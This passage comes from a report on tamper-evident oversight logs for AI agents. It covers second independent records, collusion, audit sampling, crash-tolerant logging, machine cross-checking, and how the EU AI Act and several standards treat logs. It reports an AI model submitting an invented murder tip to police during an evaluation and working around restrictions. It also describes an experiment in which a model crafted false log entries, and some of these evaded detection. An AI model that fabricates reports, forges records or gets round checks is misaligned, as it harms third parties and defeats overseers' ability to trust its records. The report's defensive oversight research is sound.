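| Type of alteration | Detected |
|---|---|
| Invented passages | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten passages | 16 of 17 |
| Omitted passages | 29 of 30 |
| All alterations | 64 of 66 |

The later test raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing passages in 15 of them, but those gaps were real and came from SWE-agent. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Adding more exceptions afterwards reduced the 37 to one, but this result is weaker evidence because the researchers had already seen the records.

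No false alarms in 84 records is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that checked 10,000 records a day would face 350 false alarms. The runs were also short, lasting seven minutes at most, and all involved programming.

The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add a false passage that the comparison would miss. Of the model's 100 attempts, the comparison caught all 65 that used new wording but none of the 35 that reused a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether a sentence had occurred, not how many times. A stricter version, which the researchers repaired after the first 50 attempts, caught all of the second 50 but also flagged a few clean records that the original version had passed.

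If a second writer gets its information about an event only from the party under audit, it can faithfully record a falsehood. In another experiment, the researchers changed a harness so that it reported failed tests as passed, both in its record and to the AI model. The ledger recorded the message to the model, so its copy of the conversation agreed with the harness's false record. The other part of the ledger exposed the false report because it had recorded the test program's failure directly from the operating system. It did so in all 11 runs where the harness reported a failure as a pass, and it raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

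### When both writers work for the same company

In the email example, the firm's IT department runs the gateway and its identity team exports the grant log. This arrangement is adequate against the agent and the team that runs it, because neither can change those records. But all three records come from the firm, so they are not independent evidence for a client who suspects the firm itself.

Whether a second writer is independent therefore depends on who is under suspicion. For the payments company, the answers would be:

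| Suspect | Record kept by another team at the company | Record kept by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Independent, if the agent has no access to it | Independent |
| Lind | Independent, unless he also administers that team's system | Independent |
| The company | Not independent | Independent, unless the bank colludes |

The ledger in *Hearsay* has the same limit, because whoever operates the system could rewrite both the ledger and the harness's record. Dai and colleagues found that the company providing the AI model kept copies the operator did not control. It had stored all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But in later runs with two other harnesses, the company returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Its copies also cover only messages to and from the model, so they can't show which files the agent changed.

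Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes having online services keep a second record of what AI agents do. Whenever an agent uses a service, the service would sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key. A prototype took about half a millisecond to create a receipt.

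Persuading services to take part is difficult. Figuera says adoption in 2026 is zero and acknowledges that services have no inherent reason to issue receipts. This is less of a problem with the payments company's bank, which already records every payment for its own purposes.

Even if the company's log had no entry 2, comparing it with the bank's record would reveal a discrepancy in refund 7731. The log would show a refund to the card ending 2291, but the bank's record would show a payment to the card ending 6058. The bank couldn't identify Lind because it never saw who changed the number. Only a second writer that could observe administrators' actions on the server could record who did.

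### When the second writer sees only some channels

A second writer can reveal an omission only if the omitted event reached it. Figuera notes that if an agent uses no services that issue receipts, its owner sees an empty log and can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. The proof by Zhao and colleagues also applies here, since it shows that no sound rule can certify compliance if a violation could occur without changing any independent record.

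Partial coverage is also less effective against deliberate omissions than against random ones. Suppose a gateway records 95% of a company's outgoing emails. If the agent's log loses entries at random, the gateway's records should reveal about 95% of the losses. But if a dishonest operator chooses which emails to hide and how they are routed, those records may reveal none of them.

The company can deal with this in two ways. It can make the second writer impossible to bypass, as Dai and colleagues did in the GPT-5.5 runs by routing the harness's only network connection through the program that kept the ledger. They found no outside connection in any of the 84 runs. Or the company can limit its claim to what the second writer sees. For example, it can claim that "every refund paid through our bank had an approval" instead of "every action by our agent had an approval". The first claim is narrower,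 but an outsider has a realistic chance of checking it.

The person checking also needs all of the second record. Figuera points out that a public log could return only some of an agent's receipts, and that their inclusion proofs would not show that others were missing. The owner could download the entire log and search it, or ask services to publish their receipts in several independent logs, so that hiding a receipt would require the operators of all those logs to cooperate.

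### When the second writer colludes

If the bank agrees to help the company hide refund c, both can leave it out and their records will still match. For the purposes of the proof, they are then a single audited party, and an outsider who reads both records is no more able to detect the omission than one who reads only the company's log.

More writers help only if they observe the same event. If the bank, the card network and the customer's bank all record the refund, the company can hide it only if none of them discloses it. But if only one outside party sees the event, adding others that see different events makes it no harder to hide. Figuera therefore assumes that at least one of the services an agent uses is honest, and suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action. A false receipt from one service would then stand out because the others would have no matching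 receipt, though he does not offer this as a cryptographic guarantee.

Collusion is also less likely when the second writer has its own reasons to keep accurate records. A bank that erased a payment would also have to falsify its own accounts, and the customer who never received the £480 would still ask both companies about it.

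## Checking the log and acting on a failed check

The bank's record of refund 7731 helps detect tampering only when somebody compares it with the company's log. Checkpoints, signatures and hash chains also have to be checked. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing" and that every commitment the logger issues must have some chance of being audited.

Four things have to happen before a change to a log has consequences for the person who made it:

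1. Someone runs the check.
2. The check fails.
3. Someone believes that the failure means tampering.
4. Someone acts on it.

Cryptography helps mainly with step 2. Suppose an auditor checks half of a company's logs, the hash check never misses a change, managers take 60% of failed checks seriously, and they follow up 80% of those. The chance that managers follow up a change is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. In the deterrence inequality, the first three steps make up p and the fourth limits q.

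### Checking every hash, but only some of the facts

Recomputing the hashes checks every sealed entry, and it takes so little time that there is rarely a reason to check only some of them. Paccagnella and colleagues timed one machine as it fetched another's log over a network and verified it. They estimated that checking could keep up with a machine producing up to 145,000 entries a second.

To find an entry that was false from the start, the auditor has to compare the log with something outside it, such as the bank's records or a customer's memory. Software can do this quickly if the outside records are complete and in a usable format. Often they aren't, so someone has to request a statement or make a phone call. At five minutes an entry, 10,000 entries would take 833 hours, so auditors usually check a sample.

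If m of N entries are false and the auditor picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When m is small, this is very close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^m. For a log of 10,000 entries, the results are:

| Sample | 1 false entry | 5 false entries | 50 false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 40% |
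| 1,000 | 10% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 4,500 | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If the log contains five false entries, a sample of 1,000 entries will probably miss them all, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires a sample of about 4,500. Sampling works well for recurring faults, such as a program that records the wrong name once in every 200 entries, but poorly against Lind, who needs only one false entry.

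Crosby and Wallach argue that when commitments are audited at random, a logger that tampers regularly has a vanishingly small chance of escaping detection. If each act of tampering has a 10% chance of discovery, a single act has a 90% chance of going undetected, but the chance that 44 in a row go undetected is 0.9^44, or just under 1%.

An auditor can do better by checking some kinds of entries in full and sampling the rest. If only 300 of the 10,000 entries record changes by administrators, the auditor can check all 300 in 25 hours. The auditor should also choose the sample after receiving a checkpoint for the log. If Lind knew in advance which entries the auditor would examine, he could make sure that those were true.

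### Failed checks with innocent causes

Most organisations will see a log fail its check because of an ordinary fault long before they see anyone tamper with one. A power cut can leave the last entry half-written, or save a new tag without the entry it covers. A busy machine may number events faster than it can store them and drop a few, which leaves gaps in the sequence. When staff move a log to a new database, the software may rewrite 09:15:40 as 9:15:40, which changes the hash but not the meaning. Memory and disk faults can also corrupt entries.

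Frequent false alarms weaken the third step. If the check fails after every system upgrade, staff will get used to rebuilding the chain and carrying on, and they may do the same after a real attack. Staff can also misjudge outside warnings, as Cloudflare's did with two reports about unauthorised certificates.

False alarms also give a guilty insider an excuse. If entry 2 is missing, Lind can say that the server crashed. Suppose the server crashes four times a year and loses 20 seconds of entries each time. That is 80 seconds out of about 31.5 million, so any particular entry has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of being lost in an accidental crash. This would be strong evidence against Lind if investigators knew what entry 2 had contained. From the gap alone, they know only that some entry is missing after a crash, which is ordinary. The bank's record of a payment to the wrong card would make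 the crash look much more suspicious.

The defences against truncation make this problem worse. Ma and Tsudik's single tag reveals the loss of even the latest entry, but a crash at the wrong moment can cause the same loss, and the checker cannot tell a crash from deliberate truncation.

In their 2017 paper *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, Blass and Noubir showed that existing forward-secure logs could not distinguish an ordinary crash from tampering followed by a deliberate crash, so a checker who forgave losses after a crash would also forgive some tampering. Their design, SLiC, encrypts the entries and stores them in a scrambled order. A crash can plausibly destroy only recent entries that hadn't reached the disk, and an intruder can't tell which entries those are from the scrambled file. Tampering is therefore likely to damage older entries too, which lets the checker rule out a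 crash as the cause.

SLiC assumes that the intruder has not been watching the file grow. That suits an outsider who has just broken in, but an administrator could have watched it for months. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) addresses this kind of insider. It shows that protection against someone who can return the log to an earlier state requires a small amount of memory that the insider can't reach until the takeover. The paper's scheme uses two keys that change at different rates. It is an improvement, but Lind set up the payments server, so it is hard to see which part of its memory was ever out of his reach.

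### The log that one wrong bit ended

Sometimes a failed check points to an innocent cause. In the summer of 2021, the entries in Yeti 2022, a Certificate Transparency log run by DigiCert, no longer hashed to the root that the log had signed. The mismatch came from one wrong bit in the hash of one entry, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

A deliberate change to the certificate, even of one letter, would typically have altered about half of the 256 bits in its hash. The chance that a different entry would produce a hash that differs by exactly one bit is 256 ÷ 2^256, which is effectively zero. Anyone could flip the bit back and confirm that the signed root was otherwise correct.

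DigiCert still couldn't repair the log. It had signed a root that included the wrong hash, and finding an entry that matched that hash was infeasible. A corrected root would have contradicted the first one, and signing contradictory roots is what a dishonest log operator would do. DigiCert stopped adding certificates to the log. Website visitors noticed nothing, because browsers rely on several logs and others could take over.

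This strictness makes sense when logs are replaceable, but a payments company with a single log can't abandon it whenever a bit flips. Someone other than Lind should therefore judge whether a particular failure is accidental.

### What a failed check leaves unknown

A mismatch between the log and one outside checkpoint shows only that something before the checkpoint is different. Even if everyone agrees that somebody tampered with the log, the mismatch doesn't show which entry changed, when it changed, who changed it or what it contained before.

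*Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* (Pavlou and Snodgrass, 2008) addresses the first two questions. It builds on the system by Snodgrass and colleagues in which an outside service notarises a hash of the database every midnight. Its method separates the date someone wrote the altered record from the date someone altered it.

Suppose an auditor recalculates the hashes every Monday and compares them with the notarised ones. The check passes on 9 March and fails on 16 March. The auditor then goes back through the daily hashes and finds that they match up to 3 February but not from 4 February onwards.

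| Question | Answer | What limits the precision |
|---|---|---|
| When was the earliest altered record written? | 4 February | The interval between notarised hashes |
| When did someone alter it? | Between 9 and 16 March | The interval between checks |

Each notarised hash covers everything before it, so the hashes match until the first altered day and fail from then on. To find that day, the auditor can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes at most nine comparisons for a year of daily hashes. More frequent notarisation locates the first altered entry more precisely, and more frequent checks narrow down when the tampering happened.

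That property also hides later changes. If somebody altered records from both 4 February and 20 February, every hash after 4 February fails, so the check doesn't reveal the second change. Pavlou and Snodgrass therefore add chains that cover only parts of the history. They present four algorithms with increasingly elaborate sets of chains and compare how much work each requires. A simple algorithm may be enough for a few changes, but the more elaborate ones are better at separating many. Crosby and Wallach object to the amount of work needed to audit such databases, because each auditor has to visit every snapshot to confirm that the changes since the last one were authorised.

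The change happened between 9 and 16 March, so the company can check which administrators logged in that week and rule out anyone who was on holiday and had no remote access. The dates alone don't identify who made the change. If Lind also controls the login records, the company needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the building's door system. To recover the original text, the company needs a copy.

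### Machines that check one another

In 2020, Paccagnella and colleagues automated the first step by having a company's machines check one another's logs. Their system, Custos, was designed for large networks under attack by skilled intruders. It keeps the signing key in a *trusted enclave*, an area of a processor that is supposed to be inaccessible even to someone with full control of the operating system.

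Custos adds each new entry to a running hash inside the enclave but signs nothing until another machine requests it. As a result, the logging step could handle over a million entries a second, while an earlier enclave-based system handled at most 1,266 on the same hardware.

At regular intervals, each machine picks several others at random and sends them a challenge. A challenged machine must sign its current block of entries and return the block with the signature before a deadline. The challenger checks the block, keeps a copy and reports the result. If the signature is wrong or no answer arrives, the challenger alerts an administrator.

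If every machine sends w challenges in each interval T, each machine also receives w on average. Assuming the challenges arrive at random, the chance that a machine waits longer than time t for its next one is

e^(−wt/T)

For w = 4 and T = 10 seconds, the chance of waiting more than 10 seconds is e^(−4), or about 1.8%. The researchers measured 1.6% in a ten-minute test with 100 machines, and the longest wait was 28 seconds. Checking added less than 3% to the network traffic needed to copy the logs to a central server.

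Frequent checks also help locate a change, because each challenge closes a block. The test machines wrote 32 entries a second and received a challenge every 2.5 seconds on average, so a failed check would typically narrow the change down to a block of about 80 entries.

The researchers then replayed a recorded attack in which an intruder entered through the Firefox browser, and added a step in which the intruder erased the log immediately after gaining full control. Other machines already had copies of all but the last two seconds of the log. The next challenge exposed the erasure three seconds after it happened.

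Spreading the copies makes collusion harder, too. Suppose a compromised machine wants to hide a block, and 50 of the 100 other machines are also compromised. If Custos requires four copies, the chance that the first four challengers are all compromised is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 5.9%

With ten copies it falls to 0.06%.

Custos has a similar problem with crashes. When the logger starts, it advances a hardware counter, and when it shuts down properly, it saves a matching value. If an intruder kills the logger, the saved value is out of date, and the logger reports an error when it restarts. A power cut causes the same error, so an investigator can't tell from the error alone which of the two happened.

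For insider cases, the bigger weakness is at steps 3 and 4. Custos assumes that an administrator or analyst in the organisation manages the keys and responds to alerts. At the payments company, that could well be Lind. He couldn't easily stop 100 machines from detecting a missing entry, but he could close the alert and record the cause as a disk fault. The alerts would have to go to someone he can't influence.

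Later work has concentrated more on the tamper window. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, also from 2020, Paccagnella and three other researchers presented KennyLoggings, which tags entries in the operating system kernel before they reach a logger such as Custos. WinSeal now does the same much faster.

Enclaves have also become less attractive. Intel, whose SGX enclaves Custos used, dropped them from its newer desktop processors but kept them in server chips. In October 2025, two research teams published WireTap and Battering RAM, attacks on the server version that used cheap hardware fitted between the processor and its memory. According to Intel, SGX is not meant to withstand physical attacks. Fitting the hardware requires physical access, which a remote intruder lacks but the company that owns the server has. Machines can still check one another at random without enclaves, but each machine's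 operator could then sign anything.

### A false police tip found after ten weeks

A complete, unaltered log can still fail to alert anyone for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

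The police department's statement, which ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports, gives the dates of what followed:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

Anthropic made the case public two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable.

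None of these accounts suggests that anyone altered a record. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so even if it had told the police on the day it discovered the tip, they would have gone ten weeks without the information. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, adds that Anthropic found the problems in a review of model activity that began in July, so a review was under way for much of the time that the tip went unnoticed.

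After Anthropic contacted them, the police found the tip among the website's submissions, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. Two organisations had each held evidence of the same event for weeks, with no reason to ask each other about it. The spam filter spared detectives a false lead, but they were also the people most likely to question the tip.

Hash checks would not have shortened the delay, because there was no altered entry to find. A person or program had to recognise that an accurately recorded action was a bad one. The model's instructions made this harder. They banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but according to Anthropic they "did not rule out form submissions". A program that searched the records only for logins, new accounts and purchases would have found nothing wrong with this run. Flagging every form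 sent to an outside website could have shown a reviewer the tip the next day, along with many harmless forms.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

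## What laws and standards require of logs for autonomous systems

Several laws and standards now require logs for AI systems or automated vehicles. Most focus on what to record, and few require that anyone be able to detect changes made by the organisation that runs the log.

Suppose the payments company builds an AI agent that sorts job applications, runs it on a server that Lind administers, and keeps the log in-house. The agent rejects an applicant, who suspects it of marking down people over 50 and complains to the authorities. How much the authorities could learn from the log depends partly on what the rules required of the company.

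### Six sets of rules and their status

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its logging duties cover *high-risk* AI systems. These are systems put to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and migration control, and systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The recruitment agent is therefore high-risk, but the company's refund agent probably isn't, because Annex III does not mention refunds.

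Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market by then.

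Two draft standards are meant to supply the technical detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on ISO/IEC 24970. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international committee writes the technical specification and the European committee adapts it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

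ISO/IEC 24970 entered its final approval stage on 28 August 2026, and *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still lists it as a project. The consultation on prEN 18229-1 closed on 27 July, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the Serbian standards body ISS's entry for it. Standards bodies sell these texts, and Zhao and colleagues report that they could not read either one. The free previews contain only the opening clauses of earlier drafts. They omit the ISO/IEC clause on storage and access and give only the heading of the CEN clause on log protection, the clause that matters most for tampering.

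The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is working on a draft called "AI Identity Management System" (AIMS). It replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The draft applies only to people who choose to implement it and creates no legal duty.

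The other two sets of rules are older. AU-9 is the control on protecting audit information in NIST's catalogue of safeguards, which US federal agencies must follow. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that can steer and control their speed on motorways while the driver does something else. Manufacturers need approval under the regulation before selling these cars in countries that apply it.

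### What the log has to contain

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major system changes, monitoring the system after its release, and letting the organisation that uses it supervise its operation.

Article 12 lists what logs must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For the recruitment agent, the payments company would have to work out for itself whether to log every score, the reasons behind it, or something in between.

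That choice could decide the applicant's case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about roles, poor delegation and weak supervision, which such logs don't capture. The recruitment log might show that the agent gave the applicant 38 out of 100 and that a recruiter clicked "reject" four seconds later, but not whether the recruiter ever opened the application. Since the duty doesn't apply yet, no authority has had to decide whether a log like that is enough.

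ISO/IEC's draft makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. The organisation has to explain and justify its choice and the accuracy of its timestamps, and specify what the system does if the log's memory fills up. CEN's draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen. A company could therefore log a missing human review as an event, provided the logging program detected that the review was missing and recorded this accurately.

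AIMS is more specific and sets seven minimum fields for audit records, which are meant to let people "reconstruct agent behavior and authorization context after execution". Zhao and colleagues point out that these fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect. An entry could show that the agent sent an email without showing who received it.

In NIST's catalogue, controls other than AU-9 specify what a log must contain. UN Regulation 157 has a fixed list of events to record. The car must record the event, date and time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. For some of these events it must also record the reason. The list can be short because the record mainly has to show whether the driver or the system was in control.

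### Who keeps it and for how long

The AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and releases it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

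The payments company in the example built its recruitment agent for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer under the Act, and nobody else has to keep logs. If it had bought the agent from a vendor that hosts it, the vendor might hold a separate log that an investigator could compare with the company's, but the Act doesn't require this second log.

Six months may be too short a retention period. If it was reasonable for the system in question, an applicant who learns of a pattern of rejections after eight months could find that the company has lawfully deleted the log. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft would require the provider to plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

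AIMS doesn't assign the log to any particular party. Kasselman and colleagues describe an identity management system as a set of functions that one component may perform or several may share. They do require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials. This stops the model from signing entries itself, but it doesn't restrict whoever runs the harness.

Under AU-9, the organisation that runs the system also protects its logs. Under Regulation 157, the record is kept inside the car, so the car's owner, who is usually not the manufacturer, has physical possession of the recorder. The manufacturer designed the recorder and wrote its software. When the recorder is full, new entries replace the oldest ones.

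### Preventing alteration or detecting it

Article 12 and the log-keeping duties in Articles 19 and 26 contain nothing about alteration. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. That wording does not describe Lind, who is an authorised administrator, or the company, which is not a third party to its own system.

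The Act does punish a company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, with a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. The payments company would risk that fine if it rewrote the recruitment log and handed it over. In the deterrence inequality, the Act provides a substantial penalty, s, but does little to raise the chance of detection, p.

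The drafts meant to fill in the details are fairly vague. ISO/IEC's draft requires an organisation to identify what its log needs for integrity and confidentiality, but lists checking the data for tampering only as something that logging "can include". VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft by a German electrical engineering association, adds that each organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs. Those rules could lawfully give Lind all three powers.

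CEN's draft defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", a definition taken from an older information security standard. A signed hash chain cannot establish either property. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise "cryptographic integrity", meaning only that recorded entries have not changed, while a buyer could reasonably take it to mean that the log is accurate and complete.

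AIMS has the clearest rule: "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident." This requires tampering to be detectable, but the quoted sentence doesn't specify whose tampering. A log with one fixed key would reveal changes made by the disk technician but not those made by Lind.

NIST's AU-9 control requires an organisation to protect its audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. For systems where a failure would do the most damage, NIST's recommended set of controls also requires a copy of the logs on a physically separate system, cryptographic protection, and limits on which administrators manage the logging. Write-once media and two-person approval for deletions are optional. The protection these controls provide depends on what counts as unauthorised, which the organisation itself decides.

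Regulation 157 leans towards preventing tampering. It requires "adequate protection against manipulation" of the stored data, such as erasure, and gives anti-tampering design as an example of such protection. The data must also survive a serious crash and remain readable if the car loses its main power supply. A hardware barrier makes sense against car owners, who have hours alone with the recorder and may have a motive to tamper with it. It offers less protection against the manufacturer, which knows how the barrier works.

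### Whether an outsider can check

Article 21 of the AI Act requires a provider to hand over the logs it controls when an authority makes a reasoned request. A rejected applicant has no such right, although Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain certain decisions that affect them. Neither article provides a way to check whether a log is the original.

CEN's draft comes close to addressing this in its definition of traceability, which says that logs should allow "a competent authority or provider" to verify that the system was working as approved and within its intended purpose. The "or" leaves unclear who must be able to verify this. If the authority must, a log that only the provider has protected is poor evidence against a dishonest provider, but if verification by the provider is enough, the definition requires no outside check.

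ISO/IEC's draft treats outside access mostly as a risk to manage. According to VDE's summary, third parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. This protects the personal details of job applicants, but it could also give a company a legitimate-sounding reason to refuse a request it finds inconvenient.

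Regulation 157 is better on this point because it requires the stored data to be easy to read in a standardised way through an electronic interface, and the manufacturer has to supply instructions. Where national law allows it, an accident investigator can therefore read the recorder directly instead of waiting for the manufacturer to send a file. In the US, inspectors general evaluate agencies' information security every year. NIST suggests using signed hashes, which outsiders can check, for AU-9's cryptographic protection.

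### A log kept, keyed and checked by one operator

The payments company holds the recruitment log, all its keys and every copy, and does its own checks, so it has level 4 control. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether such a log could still meet each set of rules.

| Rules | What to record | Who keeps it | Alteration | Outside check | Would one operator's log do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
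| AI Act | Events relevant to three purposes; a fixed list only for remote biometric identification | Provider and deployer, as far as each controls the logs | No specific rule | Authorities can request logs | Probably yes |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Events chosen by risk | Set by governance rules | Organisation identifies its own integrity needs; tamper checks optional | Conditional access | Probably yes |
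| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Events chosen by risk and purpose | Mainly a matter for the provider's design | Clause not public | Authority "or provider" can verify | Unclear |
| AIMS (draft) | Seven minimum fields | Not assigned | Detection | No named outside checker | Only if tampering by the operator doesn't count |
| AU-9 | Left to other controls | The organisation | Both | Through separate evaluations | Yes, with extra safeguards for the most sensitive systems |
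| UN Regulation 157 | Fixed list of driving events | The car | Mainly prevention | Standard interface | Not with the log only on the manufacturer's servers |

The verdict on the AI Act is "probably" because an authority could argue that a log its owner can silently rewrite does not provide an appropriate level of traceability. This is a good argument, particularly for systems whose mistakes are hard to reverse. But Article 12 requires a level "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and a company could reply that its system is meant to sort job applications, not to withstand fraud by its own management. Zhao and colleagues make the related criticism that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records or writers would settle a particular claim. This matters because, as their proof about incomplete logs shows, no sound rule can certify compliance from the audited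 party's log alone.

For AIMS, whether the company's log complies depends on how an implementer reads "tamper-evident". If the term means that checking the log must reveal any change to recorded entries, the log fails, because a check would not reveal changes made by the company. An implementer thinking only of outside attackers could add a hash chain and a key, and sincerely report that the log complies. A customer who relied on that report would have no protection against tampering by the company.

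### The case for leaving the details to standards

The AI Act is vague about logging for good reasons. It covers recruitment software, face recognition and AI in lifts, and no single list of events would suit all three. According to ISO/IEC's draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and what is relevant can change after that. Logging also costs money and can slow a system down. Regulation 157 could be specific because it covers one kind of machine and mostly one question.

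Cryptographic details written into law also become outdated. If the Act had named a signature algorithm in 2024, lawmakers would now have to consider whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect it. Replacing an algorithm in a standard is much easier than amending a law that 27 countries negotiated.

Relying on standards also has drawbacks. The European Commission postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. People affected by a system may also have to pay to read the rules that protect them. That could change, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety.

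Whether a log must be protected from the company that runs it is better decided in law than in a technical standard. The decision is about whom the public should have to trust, which engineers have no special authority to settle, and it doesn't go out of date as hash functions do. Standards are the right place to choose hash functions, record formats and checkpoint intervals. The AI Act could require that an authority be able to detect changes the provider makes to a log, and leave the method to a standard. SEC Rule 17a-4 works somewhat like this, since it specifies what must be reconstructable from a broker-dealer's audit trail and lets the firm choose the technology.

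Zhao and colleagues suggest an addition to standards that committees could make without waiting for lawmakers. Each organisation would name a second system, such as a mail gateway, to record each kind of consequential action an agent takes, and would routinely compare the two records. The second record would hold only the fields needed for the comparison, to limit the personal data it exposes. In the recruitment case, an outside email provider could record every rejection letter. Comparing its record with the company's log would reveal any rejection missing from the log, but not whether the agent had marked the applicant down for being over 50.

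## How to design an oversight log for an autonomous system

An oversight log is an audit log that people use to supervise an autonomous system, such as an AI agent. Most rules for these logs don't specify whose tampering must be detectable, so the designer has to decide.

### Three possible insiders

Many AI agents can run commands and delete files on the machine where they work. If the harness stores an agent's log there, in a file that the agent has permission to change, the agent has storage access. It could delete the log while following an instruction to free up disk space. The permission alone makes the log weak evidence about the agent, so a designer doesn't need to predict the agent's motives or find cases of agents altering records.

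The company that deploys the agent can change the log too, since it runs the harness and usually holds the keys. An AI developer can likewise change the logs of its own models, which it trains, tests and uses for its own work. The developer's records may be the hardest for outsiders to check. A refund leaves traces with a bank and a customer, but when a developer's agent edits the developer's own code, the change may be completely invisible to outsiders.

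| Insider | Who needs protection | A record beyond the insider's reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The company that deploys it | A log on a machine where the agent has no account |
| The deploying company | Customers and regulators | The bank's payment records, or checkpoints at an outside auditor |
| The developer | Regulators and the public | Checkpoints at an outside evaluator |

A claim that an oversight log is tamper-evident should name which of these insiders it covers.

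### Eight principles and their costs

| Principle | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded party is not the only writer | Its own log would pass every check even if it left an action out | A second system to run, and false alarms when the records differ for innocent reasons |
| Consequential actions pass through a gateway that records them first | A crash can't then leave an action without a record | A delay to every action, and another machine that can fail |
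| Approvals name the action's exact details | Otherwise an approval for one refund could serve for another | A new approval whenever a detail changes |
| Keys, storage and checking have different owners | Hiding a change then takes several people | More staff and slower repairs |
| Checkpoints leave the organisation on a schedule | The company can't rewrite what they cover without contradicting them | Fees, and an outsider who has to keep them |
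| Copies survive deletion | A checkpoint can reveal a loss but can't restore what was there | Storage, and mistakes that nobody can remove |
| The company can erase private content without breaking the chain | Customers may have a right to erasure | The loss of some evidence |
| Someone has the job of checking and responding | A failed check has no effect if nobody sees it | Staff time every day |

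A company doesn't need to apply all eight to everything an agent does. Brömme recommends matching the effort to the risk. Approvals, data transfers and changes to an agent's permissions might each get their own checkpoint, while routine messages between agents go in the next batch. Recording less also reduces how much private information the log exposes.

### Recording an action before it happens

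A *gateway* is a program between an agent and the systems it acts on. When the agent asks for a refund, the gateway logs the request, sends it to the bank, and then logs the bank's reply. A crash partway through leaves a request with no reply in the log, and someone can ask the bank whether the refund went through.

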